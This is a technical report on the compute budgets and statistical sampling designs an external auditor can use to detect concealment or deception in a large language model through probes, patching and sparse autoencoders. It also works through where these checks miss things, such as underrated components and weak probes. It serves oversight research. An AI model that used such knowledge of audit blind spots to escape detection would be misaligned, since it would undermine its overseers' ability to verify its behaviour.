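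For Chinchilla, the compute needed depends on how finely the auditor divides the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions on a prompt of 1,024 word-pieces, which matches the published dimensions (80 layers × 32,768 neurons × 1,024 positions = 2.68 billion). Patching each one separately takes 2.68 billion forward passes of 1.4 × 10^14 operations, or about 3.8 × 10^23 operations in total. Training Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10^23 operations, or 6.3 × 10^23 by a slightly more accurate count in the same paper. Patching every neuron position for one prompt pair would therefore take between 60% and 70% as much compute as training the model.

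| What the auditor patches, one at a time | Forward passes per prompt pair | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attention head, at all positions together | 5,120 | 7 × 10^17 | 31 minutes |
| Each neuron, at all positions together | 2.6 million | 4 × 10^20 | 11 days |
| Each neuron at each position | 2.7 billion | 4 × 10^23 | 30 years |

A careful programmer could roughly halve the first two figures, because a patch affects only later layers. The last could fall to about a quarter, because a patch at one position also leaves earlier positions unchanged. But doubling the prompt length doubles both the number of positions and the compute for each pass, so patching every neuron position on a 100,000-piece transcript from an AI agent would take several thousand times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

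Patching every head is clearly feasible. For a random sample of 299 prompt pairs, it would take one chip about six days, or several dozen chips a few hours. Working with heads gives a coarser finding, though, because a head can do several jobs at once.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically that patching one site at a time cannot detect some interactions between components, so even a full sweep of neurons would miss them. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour continues when only one is patched, and both can appear unimportant. Testing all pairs of heads in Chinchilla would take 13 million forward passes per prompt pair, and testing all pairs of neuron positions would take 3.6 × 10^18.

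### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces these separate experiments with an estimate from calculus. The auditor multiplies each activation's gradient by the size of the change that patching would make:

estimated effect = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original) × gradient

If a neuron's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is −0.15. One backward pass produces the gradients for the whole model. Syed and colleagues use the same formula for connections. For either neurons or connections, each prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to four forward passes, however many components there are. For Chinchilla, that is 5.7 × 10^14 operations, or about 1.4 seconds, compared with 30 years for patching every neuron position.

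The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate throughout the swap, which is often false. On one task in a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about double the exact ones. The method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC in most of their tests, so it seems better at ranking components than at measuring their effects.

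Kramár and colleagues therefore rank components by estimated effect and run exact patching only on the highest-ranked ones. Checking the top 1,000 in Chinchilla would take about six minutes per prompt pair. This reveals components whose effects were overestimated, but not those whose effects were underestimated. The same paper offers a statistical test for the underestimated ones.

The estimate can underrate a component for two main reasons, and correcting for either takes extra compute. First, an attention head may already be giving nearly all its attention to one word, so that a slight change makes no difference although a large one would. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention step exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Second, a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, and a small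 error in the estimate can then hide a large true effect. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's contribution blocked. In Chinchilla, these repeated passes take as much compute as 160 forward passes, which brings the total time to about a minute.

Integrated gradients are another way to deal with flat spots. The auditor averages the gradient over several blends of the original and altered prompts, instead of using the gradient at the original prompt alone. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough on GPT-2 small. This raises the compute from about 4 forward passes to 16, less than a fivefold increase because the auditor needs the altered prompt's activations only once. Across six tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, though exact patching sometimes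 did better than both. Another version blends the activations inside the model instead of the inputs. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, this version has to repeat the process for each layer. With 80 layers and five blends, it could take as much compute as 1,200 forward passes per prompt pair.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) appears to give better estimates than attribution patching for the same amount of compute. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from an older technique that traces a model's output back through its layers. In tests on 100 prompt pairs with GPT-2 Large, its estimates for the outputs of feed-forward blocks had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP takes more work to set up because each type of layer needs a suitable rule, and an auditor who meets an unfamiliar architecture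 would have to choose or derive one.

### Circuits without patched activations

Two methods from 2026 avoid patching. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on each input and saves the activations, then uses sparse regression to predict each component's activation from as few earlier components as possible. This requires no backward pass or altered prompts. The regression also takes compute, and the paper guarantees a saving over integrated gradients only when prompts are long enough relative to the number of places being studied in the model. On a benchmark with known circuits, the method's accuracy was similar to that of attribution patching.

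The method appeals to auditors because it needs only saved activations, which a developer could hand over without giving access to the running model. However, Yin and colleagues say the method doesn't recover the causal effect of each connection. If two components respond to the same feature of the text, a regression can link them even when neither affects the other.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves labour instead of compute. It takes gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that the paraphrases share, so nobody has to design altered prompts. On twelve tasks in two small models, its results were comparable to or better than those of attribution patching. But it uses gradients for the weights, not the activations, so storing just one for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number would take about 140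 gigabytes, and the method compares many of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward units for an audit, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better ones. Its first half, the encoder, converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations by adding up one fixed pattern for each active feature. Training balances two aims:

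loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

A larger λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million features on Google's Gemma 3 models, aiming for 10 to 150 active features at a time. They also trained transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input and so help trace computation from one layer to the next.

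The autoencoder's main advantage over a probe is that nobody has to specify in advance what it should find, but training it takes a lot of text. The first Gemma Scope, in 2024, used 4 billion word-pieces to train a dictionary of 16,000 features and 16 billion to train one with a million features, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). For Gemma 2 2B, the million-feature dictionary has nearly 5 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model. The whole project used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3.

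Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a bigger release, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues note that, without special software, the compute for dictionaries that span several layers grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained dictionaries that connect all the layers for only the two smallest models.

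An auditor doesn't need a whole suite of dictionaries. Suppose the auditor trains just one, with 262,000 features, on 8 billion tokens for one layer of Chinchilla.

- Running the model on that text takes 1.1 × 10^21 operations.
- Training the dictionary takes another 2 × 10^20.
- Storing the layer's activations takes about 130 terabytes at two bytes per number.

The total is roughly 0.2% of Chinchilla's training compute, or 38 days on the chip. The same compute would be enough for attribution patching on 2.3 million prompt pairs. Training dictionaries for all 80 layers would take about 3% of Chinchilla's training compute, since one run of the model can supply the activations for every layer. Those activations would fill more than 10 petabytes. The auditor could avoid storing them by training the dictionaries while the model runs, but would then have to run the model again each time the settings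 changed.

Such changes are common and often take more compute than the final run. One run on a small model takes little compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on an older A100 chip, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports about 3 hours on an H200 for most single-layer transcoders. But the latter paper's runs and tuning for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours in total. An auditor who budgets for a single run will probably run out of compute. Using the finished tools took much less time, about 9 hours for a case study on features related to distress.

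Storing activations can be a problem even at small scale. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports 336 gigabytes of activations for 18 layers of a biology model, from about 4 million positions per layer. A developer may also object to that much data leaving its premises, since activations can reveal a lot about the model and its users' text.

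The features in a trained dictionary come without labels, so somebody has to work out what each one means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. At two minutes per feature, one person would need about 14 working weeks to label 16,000 features, and more than four years to label 262,000. Researchers increasingly give this work to language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used between 50,000 and 80,000 calls to Claude to judge features in one of its evaluations. An auditor can avoid most of the work by labelling only the features that are active in the sample or that rank high in attribution patching. Some features may not be worth training a dictionary to find, because the same paper found that many transcoder features closely match neurons the model already has.

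### Using the developer's dictionary

If the developer has already trained a dictionary, the auditor can skip most of the fixed computation. Applying the 262,000-feature dictionary to one layer adds only about 3% to a forward pass. Anyone can download Gemma Scope 2, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers dictionaries for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. An auditor of a closed model has to ask whether the developer has one. Developers may become less likely to have one, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team has deprioritised fundamental research on these tools, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

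An auditor can reasonably reuse a dictionary if it was made for the same version of the model and for text like the text under audit. A dictionary for a closely related model can be a starting point. McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for chat models by continuing to train the ones for the base models, using user prompts from two public datasets and the models' own replies. An auditor could do the same after a developer updates its model, which should take much less compute than starting again. The training text is the dictionary's sampling frame, so a dictionary trained on ordinary chat may have no feature for something that happens only when the model runs as an agent.

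An auditor who borrows the developer's dictionary gives up some independence. The developer has chosen the text, the number of features and perhaps the labels, and any of these choices can unintentionally hide a problem. Accountants test a company's records before relying on them, and the auditor could similarly measure how accurately the dictionary reconstructs activations on the auditor's own inputs, which takes only forward passes. The auditor should also write new labels for every feature the conclusion depends on. With more compute, the auditor could train a small dictionary for one layer and check whether it leads to the same findings. Positive findings are safer than negative ones because the auditor can confirm a suspicious feature by patching it. The absence of a deception feature from a borrowed dictionary is very weak evidence that the model lacks one.

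### Descriptions in words

Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model receives an activation and a question, such as what the other model is trying to do, and writes a reply. Researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer, for example because they chose the text that produced the activation.

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 million word-pieces of such questions would take about 15 hours on the chip. After that, generating a reply of 100 word-pieces takes about a tenth of the computation of a forward pass on the 1,024-piece prompt, but more than a tenth of the time, because the model writes one piece at a time. Asking about every position in one layer would take as much computation as about 100 forward passes, and covering all 80 layers would take as much as about 8,000.

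Having a model describe activations in words is probably the quickest way for an auditor with little time to get ideas, since the answers need no further labelling. But the answers are hard to check, because the describing model can produce a plausible one by guessing from the topic of the text, and nobody has a large set of activations from models with known hidden goals to test it on. An auditor should treat a worrying description as a lead and test it with a probe or a patching experiment.

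### The costs compared

Every method in the table needs at least the model's activations, which outside evaluators rarely get. The table gives compute in forward passes on the same prompt, and the figures that depend on model size are for Chinchilla.

| Method | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Access needed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples, with one forward pass each | 1 per input | Read activations | How often a signal occurs, if the auditor knows what share of cases the probe catches |
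| Logit lens | None | Up to 1.5 per input | Read activations and the final step's weights | Which words a layer's activations favour |
| Activation patching | Designing prompt pairs | 1 per component per pair, plus 2 per pair | Read and overwrite activations | The effect of one component, for the chosen prompts and measure |
| Attribution patching | Designing prompt pairs | 4 per pair for all components | Activations and gradients | Which components to patch exactly |
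| Integrated gradients, five blends | Designing prompt pairs | About 16 per pair, or up to 1,200 if repeated for each layer | Activations and gradients | Which components to patch exactly, with fewer missed |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | Prompt pairs, and rules for each type of layer | 4 per pair for all components | Activations and a modified backward pass | Which components to patch exactly |
| Sparse regression | Choosing which parts to compare | 1 per input, plus the regression | Read activations | Which components vary together, but not their effects |
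| Sparse autoencoder | About 10^21 operations per layer, plus tuning and labels, or much less with a borrowed dictionary | About 1.03 per input for one layer | Read activations, in bulk for training | How often a feature occurs, and its effect if the auditor also patches it |
| Model that describes activations | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | 1 per input, plus about 0.1 per answer | Read activations, and usually the weights for fine-tuning | Leads to test by other methods |

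## How should a limited budget be divided?

A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection. It is easy to defend, but an auditor whose compute budget covers only a few hundred tests would rather run most of them where problems seem likely. Survey statisticians worked out how to do this without biasing the estimate, and most of what an auditor needs had been published by 1977.

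A sample chosen to look typical can still give wrong estimates. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani needed to keep about 15% of the records from the 1921 census, because the rest were due for destruction. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national average on several known characteristics, such as the birth rate. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that this works only under special conditions, chiefly that the quantity being estimated has a straight-line relationship with the known one. His plot of income against birth rate for the Italian districts was far from a straight line. He recommended taking random samples from every part of the population instead. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review in Statistics Canada's journal, credits him with laying the foundations of probability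 sampling.

A developer who gives an auditor a "representative" set of prompts, chosen to have the right mix of languages and lengths, is using the Italian method. The set may match real traffic on everything the developer measured, yet the model may deceive people more or less often on those prompts than it does in real traffic.

### Unequal chances of selection

Random selection doesn't require equal chances. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general method for samples in which some items are more likely to be drawn than others. If item *i* has the value *y*ᵢ and a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, the estimated population total is

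estimated total = sum of *y*ᵢ / πᵢ over the sampled items

An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection is counted ten times, to account for the nine similar items that the auditor didn't draw. This weighting is unbiased because item *i* contributes *y*ᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution over all possible samples is *y*ᵢ.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* checks this on three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A statistician draws one farm at a time, twice, with chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on each draw, and can draw the same farm both times. The farms' chances of being drawn at least once are 0.51, 0.36 and 0.75. If the first two farms are drawn, the estimate is 11/0.51 + 6/0.36 = 38.2. Single estimates range from 16.7 to 54.9, but their average over all possible draws is exactly 42. Ignoring the unequal chances and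 multiplying the average draw by three would give 51 on average, because the biggest farm is drawn most often.

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 logged conversations, of which a probe has flagged 2,000 as suspicious. The auditor reads a random sample of 200 flagged conversations and 98 of the other 98,000, and finds 60 bad conversations among the flagged ones and one among the rest. About 20% of the conversations read were bad, but this is a poor estimate for the logs as a whole because the auditor read a much larger share of the flagged conversations. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 10 in the logs, and each of the others represents 1,000, so the estimate is 60 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,600 bad conversations, or 1.6%.

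That single bad conversation in the second group accounts for 1,000 of the 1,600. The estimate would have been 0.6% if the auditor had missed it, and 2.6% if the auditor had found a second one there.

The auditor must know every item's chance of selection and make sure that none is zero. If the developer removes some conversations from the logs before sampling, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Conversations that the auditor finds by searching or by attacking the model usually have no known chance of selection. The auditor can still include those that belong to the population by moving them to a separate group before drawing the random sample, examining all of them and giving each a weight of 1.

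Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weights to monitor an AI system that makes a stream of decisions. A person reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a random fraction γ of the others. An error found in a 1% spot check counts 100 times when the algorithm adjusts the threshold. The aim is to keep the share of errors that nobody reviews close to a target, and the method guarantees that the gap is at most

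(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

where η is the size of each adjustment. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the errors arise, so it holds even if the system adapts to the reviews. With γ = 1% and η = 0.1, though, the gap could be as large as 11 percentage points after 1,000 errors, and 1.1 points after 10,000. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and they offer a different error measure for that case. An auditor who visits for two weeks will seldom see enough errors to use the original one.

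### Dividing the sample among strata

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each and weights the results by stratum size. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) gives the example of estimating the total number of people in 64 large American cities in 1930, which was 19.6 million. A simple random sample of 24 cities gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.4 million. If the 16 largest cities form one stratum and the other 48 form another, sampling both at the same rate cuts the standard error to 1.4 million, and taking 12 cities from each cuts it to 1.0 million. Sampling the large cities at a higher rate helps because they differ from one another far more than the small ones do.

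Neyman had derived the general rule, which is to make the sample from each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. For Cochran's cities this gives 12 from each, after rounding. Cochran also allows for costs that differ between strata:

sample size in a stratum ∝ size × standard deviation / √(cost per item)

The allocation rule comes from using each forward pass where it most reduces the variance of the estimate. A stratum with share *W* of the population and standard deviation *S* adds *W*²*S*²/*n* to the variance when the auditor samples *n* items from it. One more item reduces this by about *W*²*S*²/*n*², or *W*²*S*²/(*cn*²) per forward pass if each item takes *c* passes. At the best allocation, the reduction per pass is the same in every stratum, since otherwise the auditor could lower the variance by moving passes from one stratum to another. So *n* should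 be proportional to *WS*/√*c*. If items in one stratum take four times as many passes as items in another, and the strata are otherwise alike, the auditor should sample half as many of them.

A yes-or-no result with failure rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is about 0.10 for a failure rate of 1% and 0.40 for a rate of 20%, so a stratum with the higher rate should get four times as many tests relative to its size.

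The auditor has to guess these standard deviations before testing. A bad guess doesn't bias the estimate, but it can waste the budget. If the auditor gives half the tests to the 2% of conversations that a probe flagged, and the probe turns out to be useless, the variance is almost twice that of a simple random sample. Neyman warned of this, and advised sampling strata in proportion to their size when the investigator can't predict what matters. Proportional sampling is also a sensible default when an auditor tests dozens of claims on the same inputs, as often happens, because an allocation that suits one claim may be poor for another.

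Neyman also considered leaving out strata where the cases of interest are rare. In a survey of Polish workers, this meant skipping districts where only 5% of people were workers and visiting those where 60% were. The skipped districts might hold as many workers in total, living in quite different conditions. Similarly, the conversations a probe does not flag may include many bad ones, even if the rate is low. If the auditor guesses that none of them is bad, the standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns them no tests, so the estimate depends entirely on the probe. A cautious guess above zero avoids this.

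Stratified sampling is already used to test ordinary AI products. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms and to one that detects credit card fraud. Experts in each field choose the strata, and the sample matches the strata's real proportions. The method then uses the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and takes the spread of their results as the confidence interval. The final score is above 1 exactly when the whole interval is on the right side of the limit, which is the rule accountants would apply.

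If the original sample in a safety audit contains no failures, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%, because none of the 1,000 new samples can contain a failure either. The auditor should use the zero-failure formula instead.

### Many tokens from one prompt

One forward pass on a prompt gives the auditor activations for every token, or word-piece, in it. That makes it easy to collect 10,000 measurements from 100 prompts. But tokens in the same prompt share a topic, a style and often the same words, so the second token reveals less than the first. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and measure the loss with the design effect. For *m* tokens per prompt and a correlation ρ between tokens from the same prompt, it is

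design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 100 tokens from each of 100 prompts and a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 10,000 tokens therefore give about as much precision as 917 independent ones. If a neuron is active on 3% of them, an auditor who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error of 0.33 percentage points instead of about 1.1. More tokens from the same prompts would hardly help, since 100 prompts with this correlation can never give more precision than 100/0.1 = 1,000 independent tokens.

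Neyman compared sampling to gambling. A gambler who stakes £100 on one even chance can't predict the result, but one who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of not winning or losing more than £15 or £20. Neyman likewise thought a sample of 3,000 small units much safer than one of 30 large units covering the same share of the population. People still sample large units, or clusters, because it is convenient. The Polish census office kept its records in 123,383 bundles, and drawing bundles was far easier than drawing individuals from 32 million.

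How many tokens the auditor should take from each prompt depends on what they cost:

best *m* = √( (cost per prompt / cost per token) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Running a probe takes almost no compute per token once the forward pass is done, so the formula gives more tokens than the prompt contains, and the auditor should apply the probe to every token. Patching takes much more compute per position. To estimate the average effect of patching one component at a random position, the auditor runs two ordinary forward passes for each prompt pair and one patched pass for each position. If effects within a pair have a correlation of 0.1, the best number of positions per pair is √(2 × 9), or about 4.

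| Positions per prompt pair | Prompt pairs from 6,000 passes | Positions tested | Worth this many independent positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,077 |
| 6 | 750 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 58 | 5,800 | 532 |

Patching four positions in each prompt gives almost the same precision as patching six, but patching 100 loses more than four fifths of the achievable precision.

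The correlation is rarely known in advance and can differ from one neuron to the next, but the auditor can get a valid interval without it. If every prompt contributes the same number of tokens, the auditor can average the tokens within each prompt and treat the 100 averages as the data. Likewise, the auditor can average within each template when prompts are written from a few templates, or within each user when conversations are drawn user by user. When the auditor draws single conversations at random from the full logs, no correction is needed, even if some users wrote many of them.

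### A cheap measurement and an expensive one

To stratify by a probe's flags, the auditor must run the probe on the whole population, which may itself take too much compute. In two-phase sampling, the auditor runs the probe on a large random sample and takes the more demanding measurement on a random part of that sample. According to Lohr's *Two-phase sampling*, this can give more accurate estimates for the same budget. The first-phase readings can define the strata for the second phase or enter the estimate directly, according to the textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling*.

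Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, illustrates the second use. Say an auditor applies it to 2,000 prompt pairs and finds an average effect of 0.40, then runs exact patching on a random 200 of those pairs. On these 200, attribution patching gives an average of 0.42 and exact patching gives 0.22, so attribution patching overstates the effect by 0.20. Subtracting that from 0.40 gives a corrected estimate of 0.20. Statisticians call this the difference estimator, and it is unbiased however inaccurate attribution patching is. The regression estimator adjusts more flexibly. It multiplies the difference between the two attribution patching averages (0.40 − 0.42) by a slope fitted to the 200 pairs, then adds the result to the exact average of 0.22. With a slope of 0.5, the estimate is 0.21.

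Machine-learning researchers have called this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023. It combines a model's predictions for a large dataset with a small set of correct labels. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that for an average it is algebraically the same as a difference estimator published in 1976, and that its improved version, PPI++, corresponds to the survey statisticians' generalized regression estimator. Auditors can therefore use the modern software with the older theory of how to divide a budget. Mozer also discusses predictions that are less accurate for some groups than for others. A correction that is right on average can be wrong for each group, so an auditor who wants to compare chat with agent runs needs exact measurements from both.

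The correction is also unreliable if the auditor trained the probe on the examples used to check it, because the probe will look more accurate on those examples than on the rest and the correction will be too small. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) notes that this dependence between the probe and the checking examples arises in prediction-powered inference when the training and checking sets overlap and the analyst runs the procedure only once. The simplest remedy is to keep the two sets separate. If labels are scarce, the auditor can divide the labeled examples into five parts and use each part to check a probe trained on the other four.

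Whether the cheap measurement is worth taking depends on its cost and on its correlation *r* with the expensive one. With *n*₁ cheap measurements and *n*₂ expensive ones, the variance of the regression estimate is approximately

*S*² × ( (1 − *r*²)/*n*₂ + *r*²/*n*₁ )

The expensive measurements have to settle only the part of the variation that the cheap ones can't predict. If the auditor divides the budget between the two phases in the best way, the two-phase design beats spending everything on expensive measurements when

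cheap cost / expensive cost < ( (1 − √(1 − *r*²)) / *r* )²

At a correlation of 0.8, the right-hand side is (0.4/0.8)², so the cheap measurement must cost less than a quarter of the expensive one.

| Correlation | Cheap measure must cost less than | Variance if it costs 1%, relative to expensive tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 28% |
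| 0.95 | 52% | 17% |

A measure that takes almost no compute still helps very little if it correlates only weakly with the exact one. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward passes per prompt pair, whether it covers one component or all 5,120 attention heads in Chinchilla. Exact patching takes three passes for one component and 5,122 for all the heads, so attribution patching can't save compute on a single component but saves a great deal on all the heads. However, Syed and colleagues' weak result on one task (R² = 0.27) corresponds to a correlation of only 0.52. If the same correlation held from one prompt pair to the next, attribution patching would reduce the variance by about a quarter. That is worth having for so little compute, but it is much less than the difference in compute might suggest.

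### Stopping early

An auditor with limited compute wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but with ordinary confidence bounds, this raises the risk of a wrong pass. If the tolerable failure rate is 5%, an auditor can pass a model that has no failures in 59 inputs, at most one in 93 inputs, or at most two in 124 inputs. Each plan used alone has about a 5% risk of passing a model that fails on exactly 5% of inputs. If the auditor instead starts with 59 inputs and extends the sample to 93 and then 124 whenever the model doesn't pass, the same model has three chances to pass, and the risk rises to 9.3%.

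Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let an auditor check the results repeatedly as they come in. A recent version treats the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the model fails on at least 5% of inputs. One possible bet multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each clean input and by 0.2 after each failure. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

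The auditor passes the model on reaching $20. If the model fails on 5% of inputs or more, the auditor will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time, however often the auditor checks the results. If the chance were higher, a player could quit at $20 and come out ahead on average in a game that offers no advantage.

With this bet, a model passes after 73 inputs if none fails, 113 if one does and 153 if two do. That is 22% to 24% more inputs than the fixed plans need, but the auditor doesn't have to choose among those plans beforehand.

 

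A bolder bet multiplies the money by 1/0.95 after each clean input and loses everything at the first failure. It reaches $20 after 59 clean inputs, which makes it equivalent to the zero-failure rule. The cautious bet needs 14 more inputs if none fail, but it lets the auditor keep betting after a failure.

The auditor can also bet against every possible failure rate at once. The rates against which the auditor has not yet reached $20 form a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid whenever and for whatever reason the auditor stops. This suits an auditor whose access might end early. The inputs must still arrive in random order, and the auditor must fix each bet before seeing the result and can't start again with a new dollar after going broke.

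Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues applied this approach to discrimination in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). Their auditor repeatedly compares a model's outputs for people from two groups and bets that one group gets higher scores. If the model treats the groups equally on average, no strategy makes money in the long run, so a large gain is evidence of bias. The method also works when people enter the sample with unequal but known probabilities, so an auditor can combine it with the weights described earlier. However, the test assumes at the start that the model is fair, so stopping without a large gain does not show that it is. To pass a model, the auditor would have to bet against the claim that the gap exceeds a tolerable limit.

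### One million forward passes

A hypothetical auditor has white-box access to a model the size of Chinchilla and a budget of 1,000,000 forward passes on 1,024-token prompts, which would take about four days on the single chip assumed earlier. The population is last month's million logged conversations, of which 80% are chats of about 1,024 tokens and 20% are agent runs about four times as long.

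Earlier work has linked 99 attention heads to concealment. To test a conversation, the auditor runs it once normally and then once for each head, replacing that head's activation with an average value. The conversation fails if any replacement changes the probability of the model's answer by more than a threshold fixed in advance. A test takes 100 passes for a chat and the equivalent of 400 for an agent run. The auditor will tolerate a failure rate of 2% and plans to test the full sample before looking at the results.

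In the first phase, the auditor runs a probe on 50,000 conversations drawn at random. At an average of 1.6 passes each, this uses 80,000 passes and leaves 920,000. The probe's flags divide the conversations into four strata. The auditor guesses a failure rate for each stratum from the developer's earlier tests, then applies Cochran's rule. The rule gives 0.78 × 0.0705/√100 = 0.0055 for unflagged chats and 0.19 × 0.14/√400 = 0.0013 for unflagged agent runs, so unflagged chats get about four times as many tests. Scaled to the budget and rounded, the allocation is as follows.

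| Stratum | Share | Guessed failure rate | Passes per test | Tests | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, not flagged | 78% | 0.5% | 100 | 4,000 | 12 (0.3%) |
| Chat, flagged | 2% | 20% | 100 | 600 | 150 (25%) |
| Agent run, not flagged | 19% | 2% | 400 | 950 | 19 (2%) |
| Agent run, flagged | 1% | 40% | 400 | 200 | 90 (45%) |

The tests use exactly 920,000 passes. Of the 5,750 conversations tested, 4.7% failed, but the auditor has to weight each stratum by its share:

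0.78 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 25% + 0.19 × 2% + 0.01 × 45% = 1.56%

The auditor calculates the variance by adding up *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four strata, which gives 1.45 × 10⁻⁶. Estimating the shares in the first phase adds another 0.06 × 10⁻⁶. The standard error is the square root of the total, or 0.123 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.56% ± 1.96 × 0.123, or about 1.3% to 1.8%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.77%, so the model passes, assuming the test itself makes no mistakes.

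With the same budget and no probe, the auditor could have tested 6,250 conversations drawn at random, with a standard error of about 0.157 points. A simple random sample would need about 10,200 conversations to match the precision of the stratified design. The gain from stratifying is useful but modest because the probe misses many failures. The unflagged strata contain 39% of the estimated failures and produce nearly 80% of the variance, so a better probe would help this auditor more than a better allocation.

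The upper bound relies on the normal approximation, which makes it a little too low with only 12 failures in the largest stratum. The auditor could avoid the approximation by splitting the 5% risk among the four strata, computing an exact upper bound for each, and taking their weighted sum. That gives about 2.2%, and the model fails. This second method is more cautious than necessary because it allows for all four estimates being too low at once, but either method is defensible if the auditor writes it into the plan before the first test.

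## How can an auditor bound what it has not found?

After ranking a model's components with attribution patching, an auditor with limited compute can test perhaps a thousand of them exactly. For the other millions or billions, the auditor has only estimated effects, which may be far too low. Sampling inputs has the same problem, because a few hundred conversations without a failure do not rule out one that occurs once in ten thousand. In both cases, the auditor needs an upper limit on what the search could have missed.

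### Why attribution patching misses components

Attribution patching can greatly underrate a component when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, or when the component's effects nearly cancel. For example, a head that scores two words at 10 and 0 puts 99.995% of its attention on the first. A patch that lowered the first score to −10 would move almost all the attention to the second word, but attribution patching predicts a shift of only 0.09 percentage points.

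Cancellation can magnify a small estimation error. Suppose a neuron directly raises the output by 1.00 but lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. Overstating the second figure by 10% gives an estimated effect of 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, combines the two corrections described earlier: recomputing the attention step and blocking one layer at a time. They tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On one pair of prompts about cities and countries, blocking layers greatly improved the ranking of the three most important neurons that the plain method had missed. Two of the three had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is the pattern cancellation would produce. For attention components, most of the gain came from recomputing the attention step. Cancellation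 depends heavily on the prompt, so blocking layers helps less when the auditor averages over many prompt pairs. AtP\* can still miss important components.

### Patching random subsets

Kramár and colleagues therefore added a diagnostic that bounds how large a missed effect could be. The explanation below uses invented numbers of runs.

1. Rank the components with AtP\* and patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. Kramár and colleagues took the top 1,024.
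2. Draw a prompt pair at random, and put each component into a subset with a small probability, such as 1%. Patch the whole subset at once and record how much the output changes. Do this 10,000 times.
3. For each unverified component, compare the average change in the 100 or so runs that included it with the average in the other 9,900. The difference estimates the component's effect.
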